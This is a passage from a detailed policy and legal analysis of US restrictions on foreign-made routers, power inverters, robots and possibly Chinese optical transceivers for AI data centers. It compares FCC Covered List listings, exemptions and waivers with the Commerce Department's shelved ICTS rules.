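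Under the router determination, a router counts as foreign if any major stage of its production, including design and development, takes place abroad. The determination does not use the 65% threshold for domestic parts that the Pentagon applied to drones. According to Crowell & Moring, foreign parts alone do not make an American router foreign, except for certain ready-made radio transmitters.

The choice of test would matter greatly for transceivers. Under the router test, a module that Coherent designed and assembled in the United States could pass even if all its chips came from abroad. Innolight's modules would fail if the company still designed them in China, even if it opened a factory in Texas to make them.

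### Whether it mattered where the routers were made

The interagency body believed that it did. It wrote that foreign-made routers were "directly implicated" in the Typhoon campaigns, and that the country needed trusted supply chains to avoid "potential built-in backdoors". This concern has some logic, because manufacturers usually write a router's firmware and distribute its updates, so a government that controlled the manufacturer could get into the router without finding a flaw.

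However, the attacks the body described did not work that way. Crowell & Moring noted that attackers typically exploit firmware flaws or weak and default passwords, and wondered whether the government would audit routers' security before exempting them. Tom's Hardware's *FCC bans import of new consumer routers not made in the US* cited experts who had told CNET that routers from TP-Link, a brand with close ties to China, featured in many attacks because they were so common. Routers from American companies had the same flaws, and the US government had said that Salt Typhoon often targeted hardware from Cisco, an American company. Krebs on Security (2025), a cybersecurity news site, reported that many of TP-Link's competitors also buy hardware from China and ship products that are insecure out of the box.

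These examples point to a gap in the interagency body's evidence, though they do not quite refute the body, because American brands also have their routers made abroad. Nearly all consumer routers come from foreign factories, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026), so nearly all hacked home routers will be foreign-made too, whatever caused the flaws. To show that the place of production mattered, the body would have needed to compare them with similar American-made routers, which hardly exist. Its published evidence includes no case of a manufacturer planting a backdoor. That evidence supports stricter security standards for all routers better than it supports a ban by origin.

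The government therefore listed routers without showing that any manufacturer had sabotaged one. It could make a similar determination about transceivers, even though no compromised transceiver is known. But officials would have no equivalent of the Typhoon campaigns to cite, so they would probably have to rely more on the argument about dependence.

### Who got approval, and how quickly

The Pentagon approved the first two router manufacturers, Netgear and Adtran, on 14 April, 22 days after the listing. Both are American; Netgear is a consumer brand, and Adtran supplies network operators. Amazon's eero followed on 22 April, and its approval also covers the routers for Amazon's satellite internet service. Five manufacturers had approvals by the end of May and 21 by 9 September, according to an updated list from the FCC (2026). About half of the 21 are Taiwanese companies or their American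 subsidiaries, and none appears to be Chinese.

Some companies waited much longer than Netgear. The Taiwanese manufacturer ASUS received its approval on 9 September, more than 24 weeks after the listing. Netgear's first approval covered whole product families, but Calix, an American supplier to internet providers, received approval for a single model in May, four more in June and two entire product lines in July.

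Router approvals, unlike those for drones, still expire. They last for up to 18 months, and Netgear's ends on 1 October 2027. A company that wants an extension must report its progress on manufacturing in the United States.

Neither the FCC nor the Pentagon has explained its choices. Ars Technica's *FCC exempts Netgear from ban on foreign routers, doesn't explain why* (2026) called the process "opaque". Outsiders cannot tell whether Netgear won its exemption because its routers were secure or because it promised to build them in America.

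The most important company without an approval is TP-Link, which held an estimated 50% of the US home and small-business router market in late 2025, according to Krebs on Security. At that time, more than half a dozen federal departments and agencies reportedly supported a ban aimed only at TP-Link. The router listing has partly achieved this without naming the company. TP-Link can still sell the models that the FCC approved before March, but it cannot import its new Wi-Fi 8 routers, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026). TP-Link plans to start assembling routers in Mississippi as early as 2027, but Ars Technica expected it to struggle to convince officials that it is fully under American control.

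Innolight and Eoptolink could end up in TP-Link's position. If the FCC listed all foreign-made transceivers, the Pentagon could exempt their rivals within weeks and leave the two Chinese companies waiting indefinitely, without publicly rejecting their applications or giving a reason.

### Waivers for updates and scarce parts

The FCC prohibits changes to listed devices, but on the day it listed routers, it waived that rule for software updates that protect consumers. Without the waiver, manufacturers could not have fixed the software flaws that helped justify the ban.

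The original waiver would have expired on 1 March 2027. In *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026), published on 8 May, the FCC extended it until at least 1 January 2029 and also allowed more substantial software changes, which manufacturers normally have to report to the agency.

AT&T's suppliers were running short of memory modules and of substrates, the base materials on which manufacturers mount chips and circuits. They could not use substitutes without changing the hardware of approved routers. In mid-May the FCC (2026) let them use substitutes for both for a year, provided that they did not improve the router's performance, market it as a new model, or replace an American part with a foreign one.

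NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, soon asked for the same two substitutions in its *Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), and the FCC granted the request in part on 9 June. Verizon also asked that its suppliers be allowed to replace even minor parts, such as diodes and crystals, that their manufacturers were discontinuing, according to the FCC's order on the request (2026).

Transceiver manufacturers could have the same trouble with scarce lasers. Innolight designs modules around different types of laser, but this would help only if the FCC had already approved each version. Under the conditions of the AT&T waiver, a manufacturer could not replace a scarce American-made laser with a Japanese one. But the AT&T case shows that large buyers can win relief for their suppliers, and hyperscalers might try to do the same.

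### When most of the supply is foreign

The router case shows that the government will list a product even when there is almost no domestic alternative. *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made* (Hively, 2026) reports that every consumer router on the market is at least partly foreign-made. The ban did not cut off supply, because older models stayed on sale and the Pentagon began approving new ones within weeks.

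This is only partly reassuring for data centers. Since TP-Link can keep selling its older models, its competitors have not yet had to replace its share of the market. The Wi-Fi 8 standard is still in development, as Wang (2026) noted in *TP-Link's Wi-Fi 8 Routers Just Hit Another Major Roadblock In The US*, so few households need a Wi-Fi 8 router yet. The loss to TP-Link and its customers will grow as buyers move on from the models it can still sell. With transceivers, losses would grow faster because AI data centers adopt new speeds quickly.

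If the FCC published a ban limited to 3.2T modules before any Chinese company had such a module approved, buyers would have no older Chinese models at that speed to fall back on. They would depend entirely on other suppliers and on exemptions, but would have until about 2028 to prepare.

Companies such as Coherent would then depend heavily on the pace of approvals. A three-week wait like Netgear's would hardly matter, but a 24-week wait like ASUS's could delay a new module and the data centers designed around it. Far fewer companies make fast transceivers than routers, so the Pentagon might process their applications faster. It could also avoid delays by preparing approvals before the ban took effect, but it did not do so for drones or routers.

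Lawyers saw months before the Reuters story that the restrictions might extend to data centers. In April, Morgan Lewis pointed out that the Commerce Department had been preparing its own rules for drones and home-office routers when the FCC listed them instead. The department had also been working on rules for network equipment in data centers.

### Power inverters

Inverters connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity grid, and many have a communications link that lets owners or manufacturers monitor and adjust them. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) listed foreign-produced inverters, a day after receiving a determination from an interagency body. The body warned that foreign firms could switch inverters off remotely or use them to collect data. It also objected to the lack of a secure American supply chain.

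The warning about shutdowns resembles the case against transceivers, but the inverter determination concerned products with remote connections, which ordinary transceivers lack.

The first inverter definition lasted 23 days. It covered devices with Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth "or other similar connection", even if they could not feed power into the grid, so a Bluetooth inverter that powers appliances in a camper van was classed as a national security risk. On 20 August, after a new determination from the Pentagon, the FCC (2026) limited the entry to inverters designed to work in parallel with the grid. The Pentagon reasoned that a failure in any other inverter would have only local effects.

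The Pentagon also exempted inverters that qualify for a federal tax credit for domestic manufacturing. It reasoned that Congress and President Trump had already decided to treat these products as American, and the tax law denies the credit to products made with material help from certain prohibited foreign companies. Without this exemption, the FCC could have refused to authorize products that the government was paying companies to make in the United States. Coherent and Lumentum might want similar treatment for any modules they assemble there from foreign chips.

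In another respect, the revision broadened the ban, or at least clarified it. The new definition includes inverters with wired connections, such as Ethernet, and those that can have a communications part added later. The Pentagon said the interagency body had always meant to include wired connections, but a company whose inverters had only an Ethernet port could reasonably have read the July text as excluding them.

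The FCC accepted the Pentagon's revision as a new determination, even though an interagency body had written the original. The Pentagon could therefore quickly correct mistakes in the first version of a transceiver ban on its own. It could also widen the ban in the same way, without public comment.

### Advanced robots

The FCC listed advanced robots on the same day as inverters. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) gave humanoid and four-legged robots as examples. The definition is broader and, according to Morrison Foerster, covers mobile, networked robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), carry sensors and can navigate with at least some autonomy. It excludes drones, connected vehicles, medical devices, underwater vehicles and fixed industrial robots, among others.

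The interagency body warned that hostile actors could take control of the robots remotely or use their data to spy on Americans. It also cited dependence on foreign suppliers, as it did for routers and inverters. Only the Pentagon can grant exemptions for robots, and manufacturers have until 1 January 2028 to apply.

The first exemption came six weeks after the listing and covers four models from Husqvarna, a Swedish company known for its robotic lawn mowers. It has no end date. The exemption suggests that the definition includes machines very different from the humanoids in the FCC's fact sheet.

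By July the FCC had learned to issue waivers for software updates sooner. Owners of listed drones had waited a month for one, but the FCC (2026) issued one for robots and inverters on the day it listed them. It would probably do the same for transceivers, whose firmware also needs updates. Waivers for hardware changes would be less certain, because AT&T and others had to request theirs.

| | Routers | Power inverters | Advanced robots |
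|---|---|---|---|
| Date listed | 23 March 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
| Definition | Networking devices mainly for homes that customers can install | Since 20 August, inverters that work with the grid and have, or can accept, a remote connection | Mobile, networked robots over 4.4 pounds with sensors and some autonomy |
| Stated risk, besides dependence on foreign supply | Attacks on infrastructure through hacked routers | Remote shutdown and data collection | Surveillance and remote takeover |
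| Exemptions by 9 September | 21 manufacturers | No individual approvals, but a general exemption for products eligible for the tax credit | Four Husqvarna models |
| Later corrections | Waivers for scarce parts, from May | New definition after 23 days | None by 9 September |

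## The July 2026 rule on components, and whether the FCC can reach a transceiver

On 22 July 2026, six days before it listed inverters and robots, the FCC extended its bans from finished devices to some of the parts inside them. Its order, FCC 26-50, denies authorization to new devices that contain "logic-bearing" hardware made by a company on the Covered List. The order mentions optical transceivers but does not ban them. It matters for the draft because it determines when a banned supplier's module would also block the equipment that contains it. In the order, the FCC also explains what it believes it can do without other agencies.

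### What the rule covers

A company on the Covered List could not get its own new devices approved, but it could still sell chips to manufacturers that could get theirs approved. In its press release, the FCC called this the "component part loophole". It had closed part of the loophole in October 2025, when it barred devices containing listed companies' modular transmitters, which are ready-made radio units. At the same time, it asked for comments on whether to restrict other parts.

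Under the July rule, if the FCC would have to refuse a device made entirely by a listed company, it must also refuse the same device from any other manufacturer if it contains the listed company's logic-bearing parts. For example, Huawei cannot get a new router authorized, so no other company can get one authorized with a Huawei processor inside.

The FCC defined a logic-bearing hardware component as any physical part, from a single chip to a complete module, that uses digital techniques and generates and uses timing signals at more than 9,000 cycles per second. Parts that use radio-frequency energy to process data also count. The FCC took most of this wording from its existing definition of a "digital device". It chose 9,000 cycles because that is the lowest frequency at which it regulates interference. The definition excludes housings, simple resistors, plain battery cells and bare motors,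 but a motor's control board would probably qualify.

Almost any modern chip passes this test. A transceiver does too, as do the signal processor and microcontroller inside it. A bare laser probably does not, because it has no digital logic.

The rule applies only to parts made by listed companies, so the market worries about exports of 1.6T and 3.2T modules described in the Chinese financial report *FCC新规落地 光模块整机豁免 国产芯片加速突围* (中财网, 2026) are misplaced for most modules. The report noted that the chips in a module run far above the threshold, but Innolight and Eoptolink buy their signal processors from Broadcom and Marvell, which are not on the list. The rule could apply to a module with a Huawei chip.

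### What the FCC wrote about transceivers

Transceivers come up three times in the parts of the order most relevant to the draft. The FCC quoted outside experts who named them among the parts an attacker could exploit. It asked whether manufacturers should have to disclose who made the transceivers in their products. It also cited the transceiver market as evidence that the rule would cost little.

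The FCC expected little disruption because companies on its Covered List supply few of the parts used in American products. For transceivers, its evidence was a market-research page that named Coherent and Innolight as key players, with a note that none of the key players was on the list. If the FCC added Innolight to the list, this reasoning would no longer hold.

The order's cost estimate would not help the FCC defend a transceiver ban either. The FCC put one-time costs at no more than $300 million, but about $287 million was for online marketplaces, which must start displaying the approval numbers of devices they sell. It gave no separate figure for replacing parts. A supplier or cloud company challenging the ban could point out that the FCC has never published an estimate of what losing Innolight would cost.

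### Objections from both sides

CTIA, the wireless trade association, complained that "logic-bearing hardware" was too vague for companies to know which products the rule would ban. The Information Technology Industry Council called such categories "overbroad and unworkable". The FCC answered by writing the detailed definition and telling its engineering office to settle doubtful cases.

CTIA's more substantial objection was that many chips have nothing to do with routing or reading traffic, and it wanted the rule to cover only those that do. The FCC replied that the 2019 act covers risks beyond routing and reading traffic. A compromised chip could, for instance, disrupt communications by causing power spikes.

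Other commenters wanted a broader rule. FDD asked for a ban on every part from a listed company, and Chris McGuire wanted to include software and firmware. The FCC declined both requests for now but proposed to revisit them. It reasoned that FDD's ban would cover parts such as nails and paint, which cannot carry out instructions.

The broadest proposal would have barred devices with logic-bearing parts from any company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. It would have covered Innolight and Eoptolink without anyone having to list them. The FCC found "minimal record evidence" for it and wrote that commenters had shown "enormous practical challenges", but reserved the right to act on the question in a later order.

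### A module imported on its own

If the FCC lists all foreign-made optical transceivers and Innolight then ships a new model to the United States as a standalone product, that module would be covered equipment. The FCC would have to refuse authorization under the rules it adopted in 2022, regardless of the July rule, and Innolight could sell the module only with a conditional approval. TrendForce's analysis in I-Connect007 similarly suggests that new Chinese models might need approval from additional government agencies.

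*The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), by the Washington law firm Arnold & Porter, predicts that a transceiver ban would take this form. The firm based its prediction on the pattern of earlier listings and did not claim to have seen the draft.

### The same module inside a foreign-made switch

Suppose a factory in Mexico installs the module in a new data-center switch and ships the switch to Texas. The switch would not be on the Covered List, because the router entry covers only equipment meant for homes. The July rule would not block it either, because in paragraph 37 of the order, the FCC limited the rule to parts from companies that the Covered List identifies as producers. The rule does not apply to a company just because it makes products that are listed by place of production.

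The October 2025 rule on modular transmitters probably would not cover an optical transceiver, because those transmitters are radios and a transceiver sends light through a fiber. Read literally, the rules would therefore allow the module to be imported inside the switch.

The ban would give companies a reason to assemble switches abroad, which is the opposite of what the administration wants. A switch manufacturer in Texas could not import the new module, but a competitor in Mexico could install it and export the finished switch to Texas.

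The gap might be smaller in practice. Data centers often buy modules separately, and the FCC could decide that a removable module needs its own authorization even if it arrives plugged into a switch. That argument would be harder for co-packaged optics, which are built into the switch. The government could avoid the problem by also listing switches that contain foreign-made transceivers, but it would then need to define those switches and decide whether to exempt any.

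### The module if the FCC listed Innolight by name

If the FCC named Innolight, it would no longer matter where the module was made. The FCC treats a device as "produced by" a company that has substantial responsibility for its design, development, manufacture or assembly. Selling the module under another brand would not change its status.

The July rule would now apply, but what it blocked would depend on how the entry was worded. If the entry covered only "optical transceivers produced by Innolight", other companies could not get authorization for a new transceiver containing an Innolight circuit board. They could probably still get authorization for a switch containing a complete Innolight module, because the entry would not stop Innolight from making switches.

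If the entry covered all of Innolight's telecommunications equipment, as Huawei's does, the FCC would have to refuse a switch made by Innolight, and therefore also any other company's new switch that contained an Innolight module. In the FCC's own example, a listing for "Device X produced by Entity A" also blocks every other company's Device X with a logic-bearing part from Entity A. The entry's wording could therefore decide whether American switch manufacturers had to change suppliers.

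Switch makers might be able to avoid the rule by selling switches with empty ports. The rule applies when a manufacturer seeks authorization, and the FCC has not explained whether a module the customer adds later counts as part of the switch. Data centers could then fill the ports with older Innolight models that were still legal to import. But the FCC could later act against those models, as it did in June with older equipment from Huawei and others.

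A listing could also restrict Innolight's products only in certain uses, as the Hikvision entry does for Hikvision's. The FCC would then refuse new devices in the listed class that contained Innolight's logic-bearing parts until it approved Innolight's plan to keep its products out of those uses.

The July order made such a listing more workable by replacing the definition of "critical infrastructure" that the court struck down in *Hikvision v. FCC*. The new definition covers only systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health, rather than everything "connected to" a critical sector, as before. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors the FCC uses as a guide, so some data centers would probably qualify, though it is less clear which ones.

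### How FCC rules classify a transceiver

The FCC's power over electronics comes from section 302 of the Communications Act, which lets it regulate devices that can emit enough radio energy to cause harmful interference. The fast electronics in a transceiver emit some radio energy, although the light in an optical fiber is not radio energy. This gives the FCC a basis for regulating the transceiver, even though the reason for the ban has little to do with interference.

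The order does not specify whether a transceiver needs certification, a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC) or no authorization. It probably needs only an SDoC under Part 15 of the FCC's rules, which covers most unlicensed electronics. Devices that transmit radio signals on purpose, such as Wi-Fi equipment, generally need certification. A transceiver emits radio energy only as a side effect and uses digital logic, so it fits the definition of a digital device. Most digital devices for business use need only an SDoC.

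Part 15 exempts many subassemblies that sit entirely inside another digital device, and a supplier might argue that the module qualifies. But the exemption does not cover peripherals, which include internal devices that connect the equipment to something outside it by wire or cable. A transceiver makes that kind of connection, though through glass fiber, and one end of it is exposed. SDoC therefore seems the most likely classification, but this is an inference from the general rules, not an FCC ruling on transceivers.

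A new transceiver model on the list would be blocked under any of these classifications, because covered equipment cannot use an SDoC or an exemption. The classification matters more for older models, which can stay on sale because they already have an authorization. If transceivers were exempt parts, the older models would have no authorization, and a listing might stop their import immediately.

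Even an SDoC could cause trouble, because companies do not file it with the FCC and the agency's database does not include devices approved this way. Customs officers therefore have no public list for telling an old transceiver model from a new one. A supplier would probably have to rely on its own test records to show that a model was approved before the ban. In July, the FCC proposed requiring registration of SDoC devices, which would make such claims easier to check.

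### Whether data-center modules are "communications equipment"

Section 302 gives the FCC power over the transceiver as an electronic device. To go on the Covered List, the transceiver must also be "communications equipment", which the 2019 act defines as equipment essential to providing advanced communications service (roughly, broadband).

The best argument against a listing is that many data-center modules are not used to provide broadband. A company that trains an AI model on its own chips uses transceivers to move data between its own machines. It may sell the finished model to the public, but the links inside the building are not a communications service. The act's catch-all for other "unacceptable" risks would not solve this problem, because it expands the kinds of risk covered, not the definition of communications equipment. Opponents could also cite *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme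 Court decision that freed courts from having to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

The best argument for a listing is that the statute concerns types of equipment, and broadband networks depend on optical transceivers. Carriers use them to connect their routers and switches, and a module works the same way in a carrier's building as in Microsoft's. The FCC would not have to prove how each buyer meant to use it. The FCC has already listed power inverters and robots, which have a much weaker connection to broadband. A court that accepted those listings would have little reason to reject one for transceivers.

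The FCC seems to have the better case if the ban covers transceivers in general. Limiting the ban to 3.2T modules would do the least economic damage but could be more open to a legal challenge. AI data centers would probably be almost the only early buyers of those modules, so the FCC would find it harder to argue that the modules were essential to broadband, although it could reply that carriers will eventually need the same speeds.

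No court has settled the question. The judges in *Hikvision v. FCC* avoided it, but DJI's case might settle it if the court reaches the merits.

### Why the FCC needs an outside determination

McGuire also asked the FCC to list the semiconductor companies that Congress had restricted in federal purchasing under the fiscal year 2023 defense authorization act. The FCC replied that it "lacks the authority to add to the Covered List on its own initiative".

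The FCC is reportedly drafting a ban. Its staff can prepare a notice and help work out the definitions, but the decisive document, the national security determination, has to come from outside the agency, probably from the Pentagon or an interagency body convened by the White House.

The FCC could also argue that section 302 of the Communications Act lets it ban Chinese transceivers without a determination. That section lets it regulate radio-frequency devices in the public interest. In the July order, the FCC claimed "independent authority" under the Act to restrict components, in addition to its authority under the Covered List laws, and cited several court decisions holding that the public interest includes national security. A rule based on section 302 would also avoid the question of whether transceivers are communications equipment.

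The argument against this is that Congress created a specific procedure for banning equipment on security grounds and gave the decision to agencies with security expertise. That procedure would hardly matter if the FCC could ban any electronic device by citing the public interest. The decisions the FCC cited involved Huawei's exclusion from subsidized purchases and the licenses of Chinese carriers, not a general import ban on products that no security agency had assessed. In July, the FCC itself declined to restrict components without a link to a specific determination, but it cited insufficient evidence and did not concede that it lacked the power.

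The FCC would also need to build a public record to use its own authority. It could do so in the same proceeding, where it has already asked about parts from foreign-adversary companies, but hyperscalers could then submit evidence on costs and supply. A Covered List entry is faster and legally safer.

### The September reports that transceivers had escaped

In mid-September 2026, several news outlets reported that Chinese transceivers had avoided new US restrictions. The reports concerned the July rule's planned publication in the Federal Register on 11 September. The FCC had set the rule to take effect 30 days after publication, and 中财网 reported that it took effect on 13 October. Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* gave the effective date as 8 September. The law firm may have counted from 7 August, when the Federal Register published the proposals that accompanied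 the rule.

In the headline of *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, 华尔街见闻 asked whether Chinese module makers could now relax. The article said the outcome the market feared most had not happened, because the FCC had not put Innolight or Eoptolink on its restricted list. In South Korea, 권's (2026) *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* relayed a similar story from the South China Morning Post, mentioning the reports of a possible import ban and then saying that transceivers had been left out of the final rule. The headline on Lee and Cheng's article also said Chinese transceivers had avoided the curbs.

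The July rule did not ban Chinese transceivers, but that is not evidence about the draft. The FCC adopted the rule on 22 July, 13 days before Reuters disclosed the separate plan. Publication in the Federal Register only set the timing for a decision the FCC had already made and was not a new decision to leave transceivers out. The rule also could not have added Innolight to the Covered List, because that requires a determination from outside the FCC.

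Some earlier coverage had instead overstated the rule's reach. Li (2026), in *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*, wrote on 10 August that the order created new compliance risks for transceivers. That reasonably describes the FCC's proposals, but the headline could suggest that the adopted rule already restricted Chinese modules in general. Investors who believed that in August would have been relieved in September, although the rule had not changed.

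On 2 September, Arnold & Porter treated the two measures as separate, describing the July order and warning that a data-center import ban "may be next". Reuters reported in mid-November that the draft was still moving forward after the September news.

### Proposals that could affect transceivers

The July order also contained proposals that the FCC has yet to turn into rules. Ten trade associations asked for more time to comment, but the FCC extended only the deadline for replies, by a week to 28 September, citing "national security imperatives".

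One proposal would require anyone seeking certification to submit a list of the device's hardware and software parts. The applicant would have to identify who made each part and where, and report what share of total component value came from each country. The FCC estimated that the hardware list would cost up to $10,000 per product. It also asked whether to limit the requirement to a few critical parts, and named optical transceivers as a possible example.

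Such lists would help officials identify which switches contain Chinese modules and help the FCC check claims about where a transceiver was made. In July the agency accused a drone company, Odyssey Robot, of falsely claiming that its products were made in the United States. It discovered the problem only because the company had volunteered the name of an American assembler, which denied assembling the drones. But the lists would miss many data-center switches if manufacturers could still use an SDoC for them, since the proposal applies to certification.

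The FCC also proposed to require certification for every device in a class listed by place of production, including devices made in the United States. It asked whether to apply this requirement to classes it lists in the future. If it did, and then listed transceivers, Coherent would need outside review of each new module, even one made entirely in Texas. The FCC also asked whether to exempt products that meet the Buy American standard or to limit the requirement to products from foreign-adversary countries. Either change could exempt some of the suppliers that data centers would need to replace Innolight.

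The FCC is also considering how to define "produced in a foreign country" for all its listings. It tentatively favors the Buy American test, but asked whether to treat a device as foreign-produced if any of its design work was done abroad, or if it fails the stricter standard for a "Made in USA" label. That standard requires all or virtually all of a product's parts to be American. Few if any fast transceivers would meet it, because so many of their chips and lasers come from Asia. A determination on transceivers could include its own definition, as the one on routers did. The FCC's choice would matter most if it didn't.

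The proposed import rules would make it harder to test banned modules. Companies may currently import up to 4,000 unauthorized units of a model for testing and product development. The FCC considers this too many for covered equipment and has proposed a limit of 40, unless its chief engineer approves more. Forty modules would not fill a large switch and would be too few to test how a new model performs across an AI cluster. A hyperscaler that wanted to try a new Chinese module while the supplier sought conditional approval would probably have to test it abroad or ask for a larger allowance.

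The Communications Act would still allow covered equipment into the country for the exclusive use of the federal government. The bill introduced in September would partly close this gap in the FCC's ban by keeping Chinese transceivers out of the government's sensitive systems.

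## The Commerce Department's shelved restrictions on data-center equipment

In 2025, the Commerce Department was preparing its own restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centers, under powers that in some ways go much further than the FCC's. It shelved them after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce that October.

### The ICTS rules

The department's power comes from Executive Order 13873, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, which President Trump signed in May 2019. Lawyers call the regulations under it the ICTS rules. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings in foreign property. The emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year.

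The commerce secretary can prohibit a transaction if the technology comes from a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and if the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The risk may be sabotage, catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or another threat to national security. China is a designated adversary, so Innolight's and Eoptolink's modules would meet the first condition wherever the companies made them.

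The order covers buying, importing, installing and using the technology. Commerce's regulations also cover software updates and repairs, and they define the technology to include "photonic" communication, according to a department rule of the same title in the Federal Register (2024). An optical transceiver plainly qualifies, so Commerce would not have to argue, as the FCC might, that modules inside an AI data center are essential to broadband.

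Commerce can act against a single company or a whole class of transactions. To act against a company, it opens a review on its own initiative or at another agency's request. If it finds an undue or unacceptable risk, it consults other agencies and issues an initial determination, which may propose a ban or safeguards. The company can reply or negotiate changes before Commerce makes a final determination. To restrict a class of transactions, Commerce writes a regulation, which can exempt some suppliers or let them apply for licenses. Violators face civil or criminal penalties.

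In June 2024 Commerce banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. New sales had to stop in July, and updates had to stop at the end of September. Customers could legally keep the software, but antivirus software without updates soon fails to recognize new threats.

In January 2025, Commerce completed a regulation restricting connected cars. From model year 2027, it bans passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian software for communications or automated driving. A ban on communications hardware starts in model year 2030. Both bans apply even if a Japanese or American carmaker installs the Chinese product.

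### What Reuters reported in February 2026

In February 2026 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that the administration had shelved restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers. The administration had also paused bans on TP-Link's routers, China Telecom's US operations, the US internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile, and Chinese electric trucks and buses, according to the story, which The Standard published as *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. Commerce did not deny the report and replied that it was actively using its authority against risks from foreign technology.

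The text of the data-center measure is not public, and "equipment" could include much more than transceivers. The department's spring 2025 agenda listed a rule on "Networking Equipment and Services in Data Centers", according to Morgan Lewis. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* describes a planned Commerce rule on risks from "certain transactions involving data centers".

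The truce was one reason for the delay, but two of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the responsible undersecretary, had also held up the measures for much of 2025, saying they needed support from the White House and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. After the truce, the department's leaders told the staff who handle foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia".

In January 2026 the department removed the head of that office and appointed Katelyn Christ, a political appointee who had worked there before. One source thought Christ might revive some of the measures if relations with China worsened.

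The FCC has since pursued similar restrictions. It listed foreign-made home routers in March 2026, proposed new limits on the Chinese carriers in April, and was drafting the transceiver ban by August. No public document shows that Commerce handed over its work, but the overlap makes it more plausible that the FCC's draft is a replacement for the measure Commerce shelved.

### The October 2025 truce

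Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached the truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Three weeks earlier, China had announced much wider export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and many other products. China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year. In return, the United States halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. It also suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

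The published terms did not mention Chinese equipment in American data centers, so the United States seems to have shelved the Commerce measure to avoid provoking Beijing rather than to keep a public promise. China kept the rare-earth controls it had introduced in April 2025 and could bring back the ones it had suspended. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told Reuters that this leverage "ties the president's hands". She said China had made clear that a stable relationship meant no further restrictive technology measures from Washington.

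Trump planned to visit Beijing in April 2026, and the two leaders were expected to extend the truce, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026). An extension would give Commerce reason to keep holding back the restrictions.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued that the United States was trying to escape China's leverage over rare earths while letting it gain leverage in data centers and telecommunications. His argument is persuasive for transceivers, because data centers are growing quickly and will be harder to supply from elsewhere the more they rely on Chinese modules. But restricting the modules sooner could prompt China to retaliate before American manufacturers have other sources of rare earths.

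### How a Commerce rule would differ from an FCC listing

| | Commerce rule | FCC listing |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Transactions, including purchase, import, installation, use, updates and repairs | Authorization of new models, and therefore their import, marketing and sale |
| Whose products | Those of companies under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction | Those of named companies, or a class of goods made abroad |
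| Who finds the risk | The commerce secretary, after consulting other agencies | A national security body outside the FCC |
| Time needed | Under 11 months for connected cars, from the first request for comments | One to three days after the determination, for drones, routers and inverters |
| Public comment | Two rounds for connected cars | None before a listing |
| Equipment already installed | Commerce could restrict its use or updates | Owners can keep using it |

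Commerce could move faster than it did on connected cars because its agenda listed the data-center measure as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Hyperscalers might then have had no more warning than an FCC listing would give them.

A Commerce rule could cover Chinese modules that an FCC listing would not, such as a new module inside a foreign-made switch. Commerce could ban the switch because of the module, as it did with cars. It could also stop a data center from installing older modules it had already bought, or ban the supplier from providing firmware updates.

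In principle, Commerce could prohibit the use of modules already in service. The executive order applies to transactions completed after its date, even under earlier contracts or permits. But the Kaspersky ban did not prohibit existing users from keeping the software, and removing Chinese transceivers would be far more disruptive than uninstalling an antivirus program. A ban on new purchases, with a long transition, would be more consistent with the department's record.

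An FCC listing has a different advantage for officials who want to move production to the United States, because it can cover goods from allied countries. Commerce can restrict those goods only if the supplier has a link to a foreign adversary. That limit would be helpful for data centers, since Commerce could ban Innolight's modules without making a Japanese or Taiwanese competitor apply for an exemption.

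Commerce could also tailor its conditions to the security risk, because the order allows it to approve a transaction if the parties adopt safeguards. For example, it could let a data center keep buying Chinese modules if the switch encrypted the traffic and the operator controlled all firmware updates. The FCC's conditional approvals, by contrast, require a plan to manufacture in the United States, which does not make the imported module safer.

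The legal risks differ too. Commerce would have to defend its own finding that the modules were dangerous, and a supplier could challenge a final rule without first appealing within the department. Suppliers challenging an FCC listing may have to wait for the full Commission to act, as DJI's case shows, but they would have a better argument that the law does not cover their product.

The Supreme Court has ruled against tariffs that Trump imposed under IEEPA, the same emergency law that supports the ICTS rules. That decision would probably not help a transceiver supplier much, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to prohibit imports.

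The FCC can add equipment to its Covered List based on a Commerce finding. In May 2025 it asked for comments on a Commerce determination about connected-car technology. If Commerce had completed a finding on data-center equipment, the FCC could have based a listing on it.

### Why the FCC went ahead

The administration has not publicly explained why the FCC acted while Commerce held back. The FCC was evidently not defying the White House, because bodies convened by the White House had supplied the determinations it needed. In a November story published by AsiaOne, Reuters called the FCC "a notable exception" to Trump's softer approach to China. A White House official quoted in the story credited the agency's recent actions with billions of dollars of investment in American manufacturing and thousands of jobs.

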